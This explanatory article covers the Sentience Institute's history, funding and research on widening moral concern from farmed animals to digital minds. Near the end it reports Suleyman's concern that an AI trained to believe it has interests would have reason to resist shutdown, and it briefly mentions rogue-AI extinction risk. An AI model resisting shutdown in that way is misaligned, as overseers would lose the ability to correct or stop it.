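# The Sentience Institute and its research on widening moral concern

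## What is the Sentience Institute, and why did it move from farmed animals to digital minds?

The Sentience Institute is a small American nonprofit think tank that studies how people and societies come to care about more kinds of beings. Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis founded it in June 2017. In its first years it worked almost entirely on animals raised for food and on the movement that campaigns for them. Most of its research now concerns "digital minds", meaning AI systems that have or seem to have mental faculties, and especially how people perceive and treat them. The institute runs surveys and experiments, writes historical case studies, and publishes its results for free. Most of the published information about its aims and history comes from its own website, though its tax filings offer an outside check on its finances.

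### Sentience, moral circles and the far future

The institute uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as pleasure and pain. It holds that this capacity makes a being's interests count morally, and that species, location and date of birth do not matter in themselves.

The moral circle is the boundary around the beings whose interests a person or a society takes into account. *Our Perspective*, the Sentience Institute's statement of principles, last updated in June 2023, credits the idea to the historian William Lecky, writing in 1869, and its popularity to the philosopher Peter Singer, writing in 1981. People usually picture the circle as a set of rings. A society gives full weight to the interests of beings in the innermost ring, discounts the interests of beings further out, and ignores those of beings beyond the last ring. Giving full weight to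 the interests of both a hen and a human can still mean treating them differently, because their interests differ. The real boundary is less tidy than the rings suggest. Americans, for example, give most birds little thought but protect the bald eagle, their national bird.

The institute separates an attitudinal moral circle from a behavioural one, because what people say about their moral circle can differ from how they act. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) reports that about 87% of US adults believe that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, while 5 to 6% call themselves vegetarian. These figures suggest how large the gap can be, but only roughly, because believing that a chicken feels pain is not quite the same as caring about it. The institute also separates the personal circle of one individual from the societal circle, which consists of laws,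 policies and norms, and it is mainly interested in the societal one.

Anthis and Paez define moral circle expansion as a change in which a number of entities that received less than full moral consideration from a community at some earlier time now receive more. The definition is deliberately neutral about whether the change is an improvement, so a critic can agree that an expansion took place and still think it a mistake. It also measures gross rather than net change. A society that stopped caring about 1,000 individuals and began caring about 200 others would have expanded its circle in this sense, even though the circle had shrunk overall.

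Three more terms help explain the institute's priorities. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Longtermism, a common view among effective altruists, holds that improving the long-run future is a moral priority because that future may contain so much value. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The institute describes its ethics as broadly utilitarian, takes a longtermist view of the moral circle, and gives special attention to avoiding extremely bad futures. This outlook helps explain its move to AI, since a group that cared only about suffering today would have had much less reason to leave farmed animals.

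### The founding

Both founders came from Sentience Politics, a project the Effective Altruism Foundation had started in 2014. In 2017 the project left the foundation and split in two. One part kept the name and continued its political initiatives in the German-speaking countries, becoming an independent association under Swiss law, according to its *Transparency* page. The research side became the Sentience Institute. Kelly Anthis, then Kelly Witwicki, had been director of communications at Sentience Politics and became the institute's executive director. Jacy Reese Anthis, then Jacy Reese, became research director. He had earlier chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities for donors.

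The foundation gave the new organization $60,000 to cover its costs until the end of the year. The launch announcement, *Introducing Sentience Institute* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), described a society that fully considers all sentient beings "regardless of their sex, race, species, substrate, location, or any other characteristic". Substrate means the material a mind runs on, such as neurons in an animal or perhaps silicon in a machine. So the founders were already considering artificial minds when they launched the institute.

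They still began with farmed animals, and Anthis and Anthis gave practical reasons. The mission was too broad to pursue all at once. Food companies were making cage-free pledges, new products such as the Impossible Burger were reaching the market, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had put tens of millions of dollars into the cause. Advocates with money to spend wanted to know which tactics worked. The institute would run randomised trials, review research on related subjects such as anti-smoking campaigns, and study past movements such as the British anti-slavery movement, but it would not rate charities. The founders promised to change direction, or even disband, if they decided they could do more good elsewhere.

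### How the focus shifted

The institute kept to its plan for three years. The Sentience Institute (2018) reported an unusual amount of outreach that year, centered on Jacy Reese Anthis's book *The End of Animal Farming*. The work in progress in its *2019 End of Year Summary* was still about food and advocacy, and included one case study of the campaign against the death penalty for the lessons it might hold.

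The first signs of change appear in November 2020. Anthis (2020), in *2020 End of Year Summary*, still described artificial beings as a group the moral circle might reach after factory farming ended. But his list of unfinished projects included a review of academic literature on the moral consideration of artificial entities. Ladak (2021), in *2021 End of Year Summary*, writes that the institute adopted artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020, "alongside our continued work on farmed animals". Artificial sentience means sentience in a being whose mind runs on an artificial or digital substrate.

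In February 2021, *The Importance of Artificial Sentience* (Harris, 2021) set out the public case for the new work. Harris argued that people might create vast numbers of artificial sentient beings, that many of them might suffer, and that academic and political interest was rising fast enough for early work to have unusual influence. He advised advocates to hold off on mass outreach for the time being, do research, and build support among people with related interests, such as scholars and animal advocates, who were less likely to ridicule the idea.

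By November 2022, digital minds had gone from the institute's second focus to its main one. The Sentience Institute (2022) described its main activity that year as building the field of digital minds research. In May 2023, Jacy Reese Anthis said the team was "almost exclusively focused" on it. The institute continued its animal work at a lower level because some donors gave money specifically for it. In 2025, it was still collecting data for its Animals, Food, and Technology survey, which it began in 2017.

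The Sentience Institute (2023) called factory farming "our focus before 2021", which suggests a clean break, but Ladak had described two areas side by side at that date. Public excitement about chatbots does not explain the move, because the institute had already been working on digital minds for about two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, five days after the institute published its 2022 summary.

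### Do the stated reasons hold up?

Ali Ladak, a researcher at the institute, has given several reasons for the timing. One is that in 2017 the founders did not expect to raise much money for work on artificial sentience. They did not mention this in their launch announcement, where they wrote about the size of the mission and the needs of animal advocates. The early grants fit Ladak's account, though nobody can now check whether donors in 2017 would have turned the founders away. According to *Sentience Institute*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, the institute had received $80,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by mid-2022, and the grants the entry cites came from that body's Animal Welfare Fund in 2017 and 2018. Another $50,000 came later from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even in 2021, Ladak complained that work lying between animal farming, AI and longtermism fell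 outside the scope of many funders.

He also pointed to the growth of other research groups. In 2017 animal advocates kept discussing projects that nobody carried out, such as case studies of social movements and a nationally representative survey. By 2021 groups including Faunalytics and Rethink Priorities had expanded, and others had taken up the welfare of wild animals. This explanation is plausible, and Anthis had acknowledged the competition a year earlier, when he defined the institute's niche as the long-term view. The growth of animal research could be a reason both to enter the field in 2017 and to look elsewhere four years later, because it first meant unmet demand and later meant that other people were meeting it.

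Ladak's remaining reason was that basically no organisation was building a field around artificial sentience, but the evidence for this is mixed. Harris himself wrote that academic publications on the subject were growing exponentially, and he discussed a 2020 survey by other researchers on rights for robots and AI. Philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were also writing about digital minds. When the Sentience Institute organised its first call between groups in July 2022, it expected six others to take part in the series, including the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours names both the Sentience Institute and the Oxford group in *Artificial sentience* as places where such research happened. Ladak's claim is too strong if it means that nobody else was doing the research, but it holds up better for the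 narrower task the institute took on, which was connecting scholars and collecting data on public attitudes.

### From "artificial sentience" to "digital minds"

The institute's vocabulary changed along with its work. In November 2021 it had chosen the term "artificial sentience". Pauketat (2021), in *The Terminology of Artificial Sentience*, preferred this term partly because "artificial" was more common in the relevant contexts than "digital" or "synthetic", and partly because it emphasized the entities that deserve moral consideration. In this usage, a machine must have feelings, not merely talk about them, to be an example of artificial sentience.

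But nobody knows how to tell whether an artificial entity is sentient. A month later, Ladak (2021) proposed in *Assessing Sentience in Artificial Entities* to look for relevant features in a given system, weigh them, and act under the remaining uncertainty. The institute also published a conference paper in 2022 on what it called consciousness semanticism, the theory that everyday notions of consciousness are too vague for a question like "is this entity conscious?" to have a precise answer. Anyone who accepts this theory has a reason not to make a research programme depend on answering that question.

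The definition of "digital mind" loosened over about two years. *Key Questions for Digital Minds* (Anthis, 2023) defined it as "an artificial entity with mental faculties", which Anthis believed was the first explicit definition in print. By November 2023, the Sentience Institute was writing of AIs that "have or are perceived as having" such faculties, and listed reasoning, agency, experience and sentience as examples. In December 2024, *2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024) referred to digital systems that "appear to have" them, so a system no longer had to actually have the faculties. Its examples were reasoning, emotion and agency, without sentience.

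The wider term lets researchers study systems that already exist. They can examine how people respond to ChatGPT today without first settling whether it feels anything, and those responses have effects either way. In 2022, for example, Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient, and the affair made news whether or not he was right. The wider term also covers agency, the capacity to act, so it connects the work to worries about what AI systems might do to people as well as what people might do to them.

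The drawback is a weaker connection to the institute's mission of getting society to include all sentient beings, because appearance is a poor guide to which beings are sentient. The 2024 definition covers a charming chatbot with no inner life but would exclude a program that suffered without showing it, although the founders put "substrate" in their mission to protect exactly that kind of being. Surveys of perception can show how public sympathy is changing, but not whether it is going to sentient beings. The institute still supported papers in 2023 on what would qualify an AI for moral standing and on how to prevent digital suffering, but its largest projects now measure what people think.

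### People and money

Kelly Anthis ran the institute for its first three years, according to its profile page *Kelly Anthis*. Jacy Reese Anthis has remained its most visible researcher and spokesman. Stanford University lists him as a PhD candidate at the University of Chicago and a visiting scholar at Stanford. The institute's tax filing for 2024 lists him as board chair and Kelly Anthis as a director.

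Jamie Harris was a researcher by 2019, when the institute named him as the host of its new podcast. He wrote the 2021 case for artificial sentience and, with Jacy Reese Anthis, the literature review on artificial entities. Janet Pauketat, a research fellow, trained as a social psychologist and had studied collective emotions in social movements at Princeton. She wrote the terminology paper and, in January 2026, the institute's most recent annual summary. Ladak has postgraduate degrees in economics and cognitive science, and he moved from writing about how to assess sentience to studying how people perceive different AI systems. Michael Dello-Iacovo served as strategy lead and later hosted the podcast. Brad Saad joined in 2022 and worked mainly on a report about computer simulations and catastrophic risks, which the institute published in 2023. The institute also supported his papers in philosophy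 journals but was not their main funder. The team works remotely, and according to a Sentience Institute job advertisement, its staff were in the United States, Britain, Greece and Australia.

The Sentience Institute is very small. It publishes its spending each November or December, so its own figures cover only part of the year. Civic Intelligence's *Sentience Institute Inc*, a page built from US tax filings, has the full-year totals.

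| Year | Spending reported by the institute, year to date | Full-year spending | Full-year revenue | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about $190,000 | $188,418 | $184,785 | $35,930 |
| 2019 | $182,261 | $192,618 | $311,462 | $154,634 |
| 2020 | $85,363 | $94,613 | $137,812 | $197,833 |
| 2021 | $109,825 | $121,561 | $215,039 | $339,739 |
| 2022 | $154,362 | $171,641 | $210,779 | $310,867 |
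| 2023 | $227,762 | $264,043 | $188,945 | $349,145 |
| 2024 | not given | $164,090 | $53,363 | $378,582 |

The two sets of spending figures agree well, which suggests that the institute keeps good books. In November 2021 Ladak called the organisation "highly funding-constrained" and put the cost of another researcher at about $60,000 a year. But five weeks later the institute held almost $340,000, nearly three times what it spent that year. Some of that may have come from December donations, and a tiny charity has good reason to keep a reserve before it promises anyone a salary. Still, the team seems to have stayed small out of caution as well as lack of money.

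FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that the Sentience Institute described as one of the two largest funders of effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. The institute did not report losing a grant of its own, but it expected to suffer indirectly as other organisations sought money and the remaining donors had more to cover. Its revenue for 2023 was only about 10% lower than the year before, and its spending peaked. The collapse harmed its field-building more clearly. The institute had meant to hold its calls between organisations twice a year, but after the second, in January 2023, it began to reconsider them because interest had declined since FTX fell.

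Contributions fell steeply a year later, from $188,945 in 2023 to $46,641 in 2024. FTX may have played some part, but so may the new AI organisations competing for the same donors, and Anthis wrote in December 2024 that research had left the team little time for fundraising. The institute spent about $111,000 more than it took in that year, but its assets rose because its investments gained $140,164 on paper. At the 2024 rate of spending, the reserve would last a little over two years if markets did not fall. Cause IQ's *Sentience Institute* lists other backers, including Founders Pledge, which gave $50,000, and the Mercatus Center, which gave $25,000.

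### A busier field

The institute took up digital minds as a neglected subject, but many others now work on it. PRISM's *Mapping the Field of Artificial Consciousness* describes university centres such as New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, whose director, the philosopher Jeff Sebo, co-wrote the 2024 report *Taking AI welfare seriously*. The leading AI companies have taken positions too. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, leaves open whether Claude is a being whose interests matter morally and refers to the company's work on "model welfare". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, attacked that stance in September in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), which maintains that AIs feel nothing and that training them to think they might will make them much harder to control. Suleyman could still accept that digital minds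 exist as the institute now defines them, because its latest definition requires only the appearance of a mind.

With a few researchers and a shrinking income, the institute has little hope of matching these bodies in philosophy or policy. It does have several years of survey data from before and after ChatGPT's release, which a newcomer can no longer collect. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) reported another round of the institute's survey on AI and morality, along with interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. The institute was also studying substratism, the habit of giving a being less moral consideration because of the material its mind runs on, and people's interactions with robots in Japan. Pauketat asked for donations to help keep the institute running.

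## Why does the institute think wider moral concern would improve the far future?

The institute makes its main academic case in a 2021 article by Jacy Reese Anthis and the philosopher Eze Paez. They argue that humanity ought to give moral consideration to all sentient beings, and that people who want to prevent terrible futures should make that change a priority. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, because a worthy goal may still be a poor use of limited time and money.

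### The ethical case

The ethical claim rests on two premises. The first is that every sentient being matters, at least to some extent. Anthis and Paez defend it with an argument from the philosopher Oscar Horta. When people decide what to do, they look for reasons for and against each option, including the good or harm it would do to anyone it affects. Any being capable of good and bad experiences can benefit or suffer from a decision, so people should take every such being into account when deciding. The second premise is that humans don't currently consider all sentient beings, since most people routinely disregard the interests of animals that scientists believe to be sentient.

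The argument needs few other assumptions. Utilitarians can accept it, and so can people who believe in strict duties or who think a human matters more than a hen. But being compatible with so many views leaves its conclusion vague. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* calls the range of beings inside the circle its "width" and the weight given to their interests its "depth". In these terms, Peter Singer's circle is a cylinder because he gives comparable interests equal weight whoever has them, while the philosopher Shelly Kagan's is a cone because he counts some beings for less than others. A society whose moral circle was a steep enough cone could include chickens and still farm them much as before.

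Anthis and Paez close part of this gap by adding that sentience gives people strong reasons not to do a being serious harm. They expect many readers to agree, but this is a further premise, and the argument against factory farming depends mostly on it.

### Why the far future raises the stakes

About 8 billion humans and over 100 billion domestic animals are alive today, along with perhaps a quintillion (10^18) insects and other tiny animals. If humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, the human population could reach 10^38, according to an estimate that Anthis and Paez take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Simpler minds would need less energy, so the same resources could support even more of them. If such a civilisation neglected even a small share of its members, it could cause far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

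Anthis and Paez consider the risk high. They do not expect much backsliding on the treatment of women, people of colour or children, because the forces that the psychologist Steven Pinker credits with moral progress, such as commerce and reasoning, seem likely to continue. They fear stagnation, in which the circle keeps growing but stops before it reaches everyone. The beings left out would probably be those that seem strangest to people. People already find it easier to care about dogs than about fish, and they would probably find it harder still to care about a faceless program that mines asteroids. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Anthis (2018) put the chance of such a failure at around 5 to 30%, but he called this a very intuitive estimate that he was not prepared to justify.

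Anthis also expected powerful beings to keep using weaker ones as labour, entertainment or hostages in threats against a rival. The model is factory farming, where people cause enormous suffering as a by-product of making food. He did not expect factory farming itself to last into the far future, because it is an inefficient way to make food, but he worried about similar systems that are more efficient.

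The case for acting soon depends on value lock-in, a point after which a society's values become very hard to change. For example, designers might fix the values of a powerful AI, or humanity might send out colony ships too fast for anyone to reach later with new moral views. Without lock-in, advocates who widen moral concern ten years early may add only ten years of wider concern, since later generations might have widened it anyway. If lock-in is near, widening concern ten years earlier could permanently change how a civilisation treats its weakest members.

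### Does concern spread from one group to another?

The institute's early work on farmed animals helps digital minds in the far future only if concern for one group makes people more likely to care about the next. Anthis and Paez offer evidence for this effect from history and psychology.

The historical evidence consists mainly of reformers who supported several causes. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the British slave trade, also helped found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill wanted to abolish slavery, supported equality for women and argued for the moral consideration of animals. These men show that one set of principles can lead to several causes, but not that the success of one cause brought about the next. Anthis and Paez also picked people who fit the pattern, and a fair test would include the abolitionists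 who cared nothing for animals.

They consider whether economic growth caused all of this progress. As evidence against this, they cite the historian Seymour Drescher, who found that the slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Britain outlawed it in 1807. His finding is good evidence that a moral campaign can defeat an economic interest, but the spillover premise is about the consequences of abolition, not its causes.

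The psychological evidence is correlational. People who prefer a hierarchy between social groups, a trait called social dominance orientation, tend to show more prejudice against both other races and other species. Belief in a sharp divide between humans and animals also predicts racial prejudice, in both children and adults. These correlations could arise because concern spreads from one group to another, or because a single trait drives both attitudes. If a single trait drives both, a campaign could change how people see chickens without changing that trait or helping any other group. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by, for example, raising people's concern for fish and then measuring their concern for shrimp. Anthis and Paez conclude only that concern for different groups "may be interlinked", and they call for more research.

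Anthis and Paez also list cases in which the moral circle has narrowed. Some societies now care less about the wishes of dead ancestors, supernatural beings and the natural environment. Some ancient Roman philosophers included all animals in discussions of natural rights, while modern philosophers preferred to apply justice more narrowly. Factory farming is the most awkward case. The circle that people describe in surveys appears to be growing in some societies, but they concede that the circle implied by people's choices has clearly shrunk if it includes the welfare of factory-farmed animals.

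A 2019 essay, *the moral circle is not a circle*, rejects this description because farmed animals were already well outside the circle in the West. If so, concern for them did not fall. Farmers gained the technology to confine many more animals, so the existing indifference did more harm. This reading fits the institute's larger argument, because the institute fears a civilisation whose power grows faster than its sympathy. It does not support the spillover premise, though, because factory farming spread during the same century in which women and ethnic minorities won many of their rights.

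### What if the circle grows too wide?

Wider moral concern could lead a community to divide limited resources among a much larger group of beings. If only the original members had a claim to those resources, the community would have wronged them. Anthis and Paez reply that a community unsure about morality should weigh each policy by how probable it thinks each moral theory is, and choose the policy with the highest expected value.

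Suppose a community is deciding whether to protect a group of digital workers. It gives 20% credence to a theory on which the workers matter and protecting them is worth 50 units, and 80% to a theory on which they do not matter and protecting them wastes 10 units. The expected value of protecting them is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2 units, so the community should do it even though it thinks the workers probably do not matter. If its credence that they matter fell below one in six, it should not protect them.

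This method works only if the units of one theory can be compared with those of another, and Anthis and Paez restrict it to theories that allow this. It can also fail when the numbers are very large. With 10,000 times as many workers, the benefit might rise to 500,000 units. If the loss stayed at 10 units, a credence of about one in 50,000 would be enough to justify protection. In a future with 10^38 minds, almost any credence would be enough, and the calculation would no longer separate plausible candidates from absurd ones.

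Anthis and Paez add that history contains far more wrongful exclusions than wrongful inclusions, so expanding moral concern corrects for a known bias. Exclusions and inclusions are hard to count fairly. Modern people do not regard their neglect of gods and ancestors as a wrongful exclusion, because most have concluded that nobody is there to harm. By the same reasoning, the many sacrifices that people once made to gods were all wrongful inclusions.

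### A 99% chance of utopia

A thought experiment gives one reason to worry more about bad futures than about missing out on good ones. You can choose whether to create a new world. If you create it, there is a 99% chance that everyone in it will live far better than the happiest human ever has, and a 1% chance that everyone in it will live far worse than the most miserable human ever has.

If the dystopia is exactly as bad as the utopia is good, creating the world is an excellent gamble, with an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of a utopia. It stops being worthwhile only if the dystopia is more than 99 times as bad as the utopia is good. Anthis and Paez make that ratio concrete by asking how many days of bliss would make up for one day of constant torture. Anyone who would refuse even 100 days should probably refuse to create the world. Someone who would require more than 10,000 days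 would refuse even if the risk of dystopia were only 0.01%. Someone who thinks that only suffering counts would refuse at any risk above zero.

Anthis and Paez ask readers only to give such a view some credence, since thoughtful people hold it, and to be less optimistic accordingly. But the thought experiment supports anything that makes dystopia less likely. As they acknowledge, the Center on Long-Term Risk tries to do this through technical research on AI. Choosing between technical work and moral persuasion requires a separate argument, which Jacy Reese Anthis had attempted three years earlier.

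### Wider concern or aligned AI?

AI alignment means making an AI system behave as its designers intend. In 2018 it was probably effective altruists' most popular way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and people kept asking Anthis why he did not work on it. Gregory Lewis, a fellow effective altruist, donated $1,000 to the institute on condition that Anthis publish an answer. His essay compares AI alignment with widening moral concern on the standard criteria of scale, tractability and neglectedness.

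To compare scale, suppose the best possible future is worth +100, the worst −100 and an empty universe 0. Preventing extinction can at most turn 0 into +100, while improving a civilisation's values could in principle turn −100 into +100, a range twice as large. Anthis called this a weak consideration. A factor of two is small in a field where causes often seem to differ by a factor of ten or a thousand. The factor also depends on how one makes the comparison, because a misaligned AI might not leave the universe empty. It could create sentient workers to carry out its goals and make them suffer, in which case alignment could also turn −100 into +100.

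Anthis gave alignment a slight advantage on tractability. He thought technical research tends to be easier than changing society, and he considered this the best argument against his own position. Alignment researchers had also produced more, including a well-regarded paper on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, while the Sentience Institute had basically finished four projects. He attributed much of this difference to money.

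He argued partly that the work was neglected. His own institute was the only organisation he knew of in effective altruism that was explicitly committed to widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future, while several were committed to alignment. He expected this imbalance to continue, because everyone has a selfish interest in AI that does what people want. His argument is weaker if one counts everyone doing relevant work. Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-rated charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, compared with an estimated $6.6 million for all alignment work.

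Those budgets are now ten years old. Anthis already saw alignment funding growing faster, and AI companies have since expanded their alignment teams, so spending on alignment is almost certainly far higher today. The institute is still tiny, so on the narrow definition his cause is probably even more neglected relative to alignment than it was in 2018, although other groups now also work on digital minds.

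Anthis's other argument was that the expected value of the far future is close to zero, which makes extinction less of a loss. If a surviving civilisation has a 50% chance of a future worth +100 and a 50% chance of one worth −98, the expected value of survival is +1. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point then gains only 0.01, while moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one gains 1.98, almost 200 times as much. For an optimist who gives a future worth +100 a 95% chance and one worth −100 a 5% chance, the expected value is +90. The same two changes are then worth 0.9 and 2, so a modest advantage in tractability would put alignment ahead. The argument therefore depends heavily on Anthis's pessimism, which he admitted came mostly from intuition.

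Writers at 80,000 Hours argued that even people unsure about the future should want civilisation to survive, because later generations could study the question and decide whether to expand. Anthis replied that survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones. Anyone who expects later generations to choose well is already assuming the optimism in dispute. This is a good defence of confident pessimism, but someone who is merely unsure may reasonably expect people with more time and knowledge to choose a little better than chance.

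Longtermists have since come to share more of his concern with the quality of the future. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes its writer's impression that they now worry much more about dangers such as extreme concentration of power, which could leave humanity alive in a bad world.

### Objections to the strategy

The best-known objection predates the institute. In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. He expected people to reach good values in the long run by reflecting, and expected those values to converge because human values do not vary very widely. Anthis replied that Christiano had not specifically considered concern for all sentient beings, which may be less likely to emerge than values that help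 people cooperate. This seems right, since a being with no power has nothing to offer in a bargain.

Christiano also objected that promoting one's own values is uncooperative when other people hold different ones. Readers of the 2018 essay made a similar point about lock-in, saying that Christians, libertarians and nationalists could all argue that they must spread their values before it is too late. Anthis answered that hardly anyone is attached to having a small moral circle, so few people would oppose expanding it on principle. That may be true for dogs and elephants, but he conceded in a footnote that people would resist including insects, and would resist including some simple computer programs even more. His case for the far future depends on unfamiliar minds like these, and Christiano's objection still largely applies to them.

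Lewis, whose donation had prompted the essay, was not persuaded. He doubted that many AI catastrophes would depend on how widely people extend moral concern. Designers might care about every sentient being, he argued, and still be selfish, make a technical mistake or lose an arms race to someone less careful, and an AI built by people who care nothing for animals might learn better values than theirs. He also thought ordinary animal advocacy was an odd way to influence AI, and suggested that if the views of AI developers are what matter, a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind would make more sense than a campaign to abolish factory farming.

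Anthis replied that direct outreach to AI researchers could provoke a backlash, and that it would be hard to move their views far from those of the people around them. He also saw farmed animals as the closest existing parallel to the future he feared, because they are vast numbers of sentient beings whom most of society ignores. He and his colleagues had considered founding the institute to work on digital sentience, but doubted that a new charity could make progress on it. Lewis had said that he would welcome a move away from typical animal advocacy, and the institute made one within five years.

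Ben West, another effective altruist, asked when advocacy would make a difference to an aligned AI. If its creators are open to persuasion about who matters, they would presumably want the AI to be open to it too, and the AI could work out the right answer later. Advocacy would seem to matter only if the creators could be persuaded, did not want to be, and built an AI that respected this wish, a combination West found implausible.

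Anthis answered that the creators may never think to include a process that leads to wide concern, so it could be left out without anyone refusing. Where reflection ends may also depend on the values it starts from. How much public concern for animals matters depends on the AI's design. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that satisfy human preferences, with animals counting insofar as humans care about them. Public concern would affect what such machines do, but it would have much less influence on an AI that examined moral arguments for itself. Designers who built in a process certain to end in wide concern would override people who would reject that result, so West's solution also has a drawback.

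### Would including AIs make them safer?

In 2018 Anthis treated alignment and wider moral concern as separate causes. He wrote that expanding the moral circle did not seem a very plausible way to make an AI follow its designers' intentions. By 2023 he had changed his position and suggested that including the interests of digital minds "may be necessary for AI alignment", because it is hard to align the goals of two parties when one oppresses or enslaves the other. He thought inclusion might also reduce conflict between humans and AIs, and with it the risk that a rogue AI would drive humanity extinct. If he is right, the two causes no longer compete, and even people with no sympathy for machines have a selfish reason to consider the machines' interests.

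Mustafa Suleyman takes nearly the opposite view. He fears that people would lose control of AIs trained to care about their own welfare. An AI that thinks it has its own interests has a reason to resist being shut down, whether or not it feels anything.

Anthis's argument is about AI that already has interests, which people ignore, while Suleyman's is about AI that has no interests but that developers train to act as if it did. Each could be right about his own case, and it is hard to tell which case a given system fits. Anthis and Suleyman also recommend different things. People can consider an AI's interests, for instance by not running experiments that might hurt it, without training it to demand anything. But how people treat AI and how it learns to act are not fully separate, because language models learn from what people write, including about AI.

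"Necessary" also seems too strong. Developers might build a system that suffered but wanted only to obey. It would be aligned in the sense Anthis used in 2018 and would endanger no one, so its owners would have no selfish reason to treat it better.

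## How is the research meant to help, and what did the work for animal advocates find?

The Sentience Institute publishes research that it expects other people to act on, and runs no campaigns of its own. Its theory of change, as charities call an account of how their work improves the world, starts with research that shows which strategies, in activism or in business, do most to widen moral concern. Activists, donors, companies and governments would learn of the results and use them to change social norms and pass more inclusive laws. Those norms and laws would then protect more beings, including some who will live far in the future.

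Each step depends on an assumption. Research can identify good strategies only if some strategies work better than others in many settings and a small team can tell which. Publishing the results helps only if decision-makers read them and would otherwise have chosen differently. Even a well-advised campaign can lose to a richer industry. The last step, from protecting hens to protecting digital minds, assumes that concern for one group spreads to others, and Anthis and Paez had only suggestive evidence for this. The institute also hopes to help build movements that can act many years from now, and nobody can yet check whether that is working.

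The Sentience Institute's first finished project summarized the evidence on questions that divided animal advocates, such as whether to use confrontational tactics and whether to ask people to go vegan or just to eat less meat. Another was whether to persuade individual consumers or to change institutions, meaning laws, company policies and social norms. The institute favored changing institutions, and calls this arguably its most important finding. Much of the evidence for it comes from history.

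### The campaign against British slavery

Anthis and Anthis (2017) wrote the institute's first case study, *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*. They condensed the history from books by historians and filled gaps from parliamentary records. They then listed similarities and differences between that movement and the one against animal farming, and drew lessons about strategy. They warned that crude comparisons between enslaved people and animals can demean black people, and based their own comparison on the fact that slavery and animal farming both involve treating sentient beings as property.

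A small committee began to campaign against the slave trade in 1787, when most people thought ending slavery was fanciful. The committee attacked the transatlantic trade rather than slavery itself because it expected property law and the autonomy of the colonies to make ending slavery harder. About 1% of British men signed its petitions over the next year, and 7% did so four years later. At the peak of a boycott around 1792, about 4 to 6% of the population refused West Indian sugar, and sales fell by a third to a half.

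Parliament still resisted abolition. The breakthrough came in 1806 with a bill that abolitionists presented as a way to hurt France in wartime, hardly mentioning the evils of slavery. By one estimate it cut off a quarter of the British slave trade, by another three-quarters. Parliament banned the whole trade in 1807. In 1823 it passed reforms to the treatment of enslaved people, which planters largely ignored, and in 1833 it voted to end slavery in the empire.

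Anthis and Anthis concluded that advocates should put political campaigns ahead of changing what people buy. The sugar boycott was brief, concerned a single product and supported a political campaign. American abolitionists asked people to avoid everything that enslaved workers had made, and leading campaigners gave this up within two decades. The study also found that people will oppose an industry they depend on. Most of the petitioners in Manchester, a cotton town, earned wages that relied on the slave trade. So advocates can campaign for a major law, such as a ban on the largest factory farms, without first turning most people vegetarian. Smaller reforms can also help if advocates present them as steps towards ending animal farming.

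The comparison has limits, many of which Anthis and Anthis list. Shoppers could buy the same sugar whether enslaved or free workers had grown it, but a ban on animal farming would take meat away from people unless good substitutes existed. Enslaved people could also rebel, and those in the French colony of St. Domingue had freed themselves by 1804. On the other hand, slavery may have provided about 5% of British national income, while all of agriculture accounts for only 0.7% of the American economy.

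A harder problem is that the history fits several explanations. Parliament banned the slave trade when sugar prices had fallen and the loss of St. Domingue had crippled France as a competitor. Harris (2019) acknowledges in *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature* that the case study does not assess which of the apparent causes mattered most. Advocates need to know this to decide what to do. If falling profits were the main cause, better meat substitutes might help animals more than petitions would. Anthis and Anthis suggest developing such substitutes before pushing for a major political goal.

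The institute studied the adoption of new technologies in a similar way. Its case study of genetically modified food compared the United States with Europe to draw lessons for people who want to sell plant-based or cultivated meat.

### Prisoners, executions and coffee

Later studies covered movements that resemble animal advocacy in other ways, often because their members campaign mainly for others. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States relied heavily on the courts. In 1972 they won a major Supreme Court case, *Furman v. Georgia*, but the victory provoked a backlash and did not last. Campaigners for prisoners' rights used lawsuits to improve prison conditions, which may have encouraged states to build more prisons, and did little to stop the number of prisoners from rising. Anthis concluded from these two movements that a narrow legal strategy discourages grassroots support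 and leaves a movement fragile. He also thought that incremental improvements can get in the way of fundamental ones, a gloomier view of reform than the one in the antislavery study.

The Fair Trade movement tried to help poor producers through what people buy. Its sales grew from just under $1 billion in 2004 to $11.63 billion in 2018, according to Faunalytics' *Learning From The Fair Trade Movement*, but this was still less than 1% of international trade. Fair Trade grew quickly once it worked with mainstream companies, but working with them also put pressure on its standards. In 2000 the American certifier let Starbucks use its seal when only 1% of the coffee the company bought met those standards. That share later rose above 10%, so farmers gained something from the compromise.

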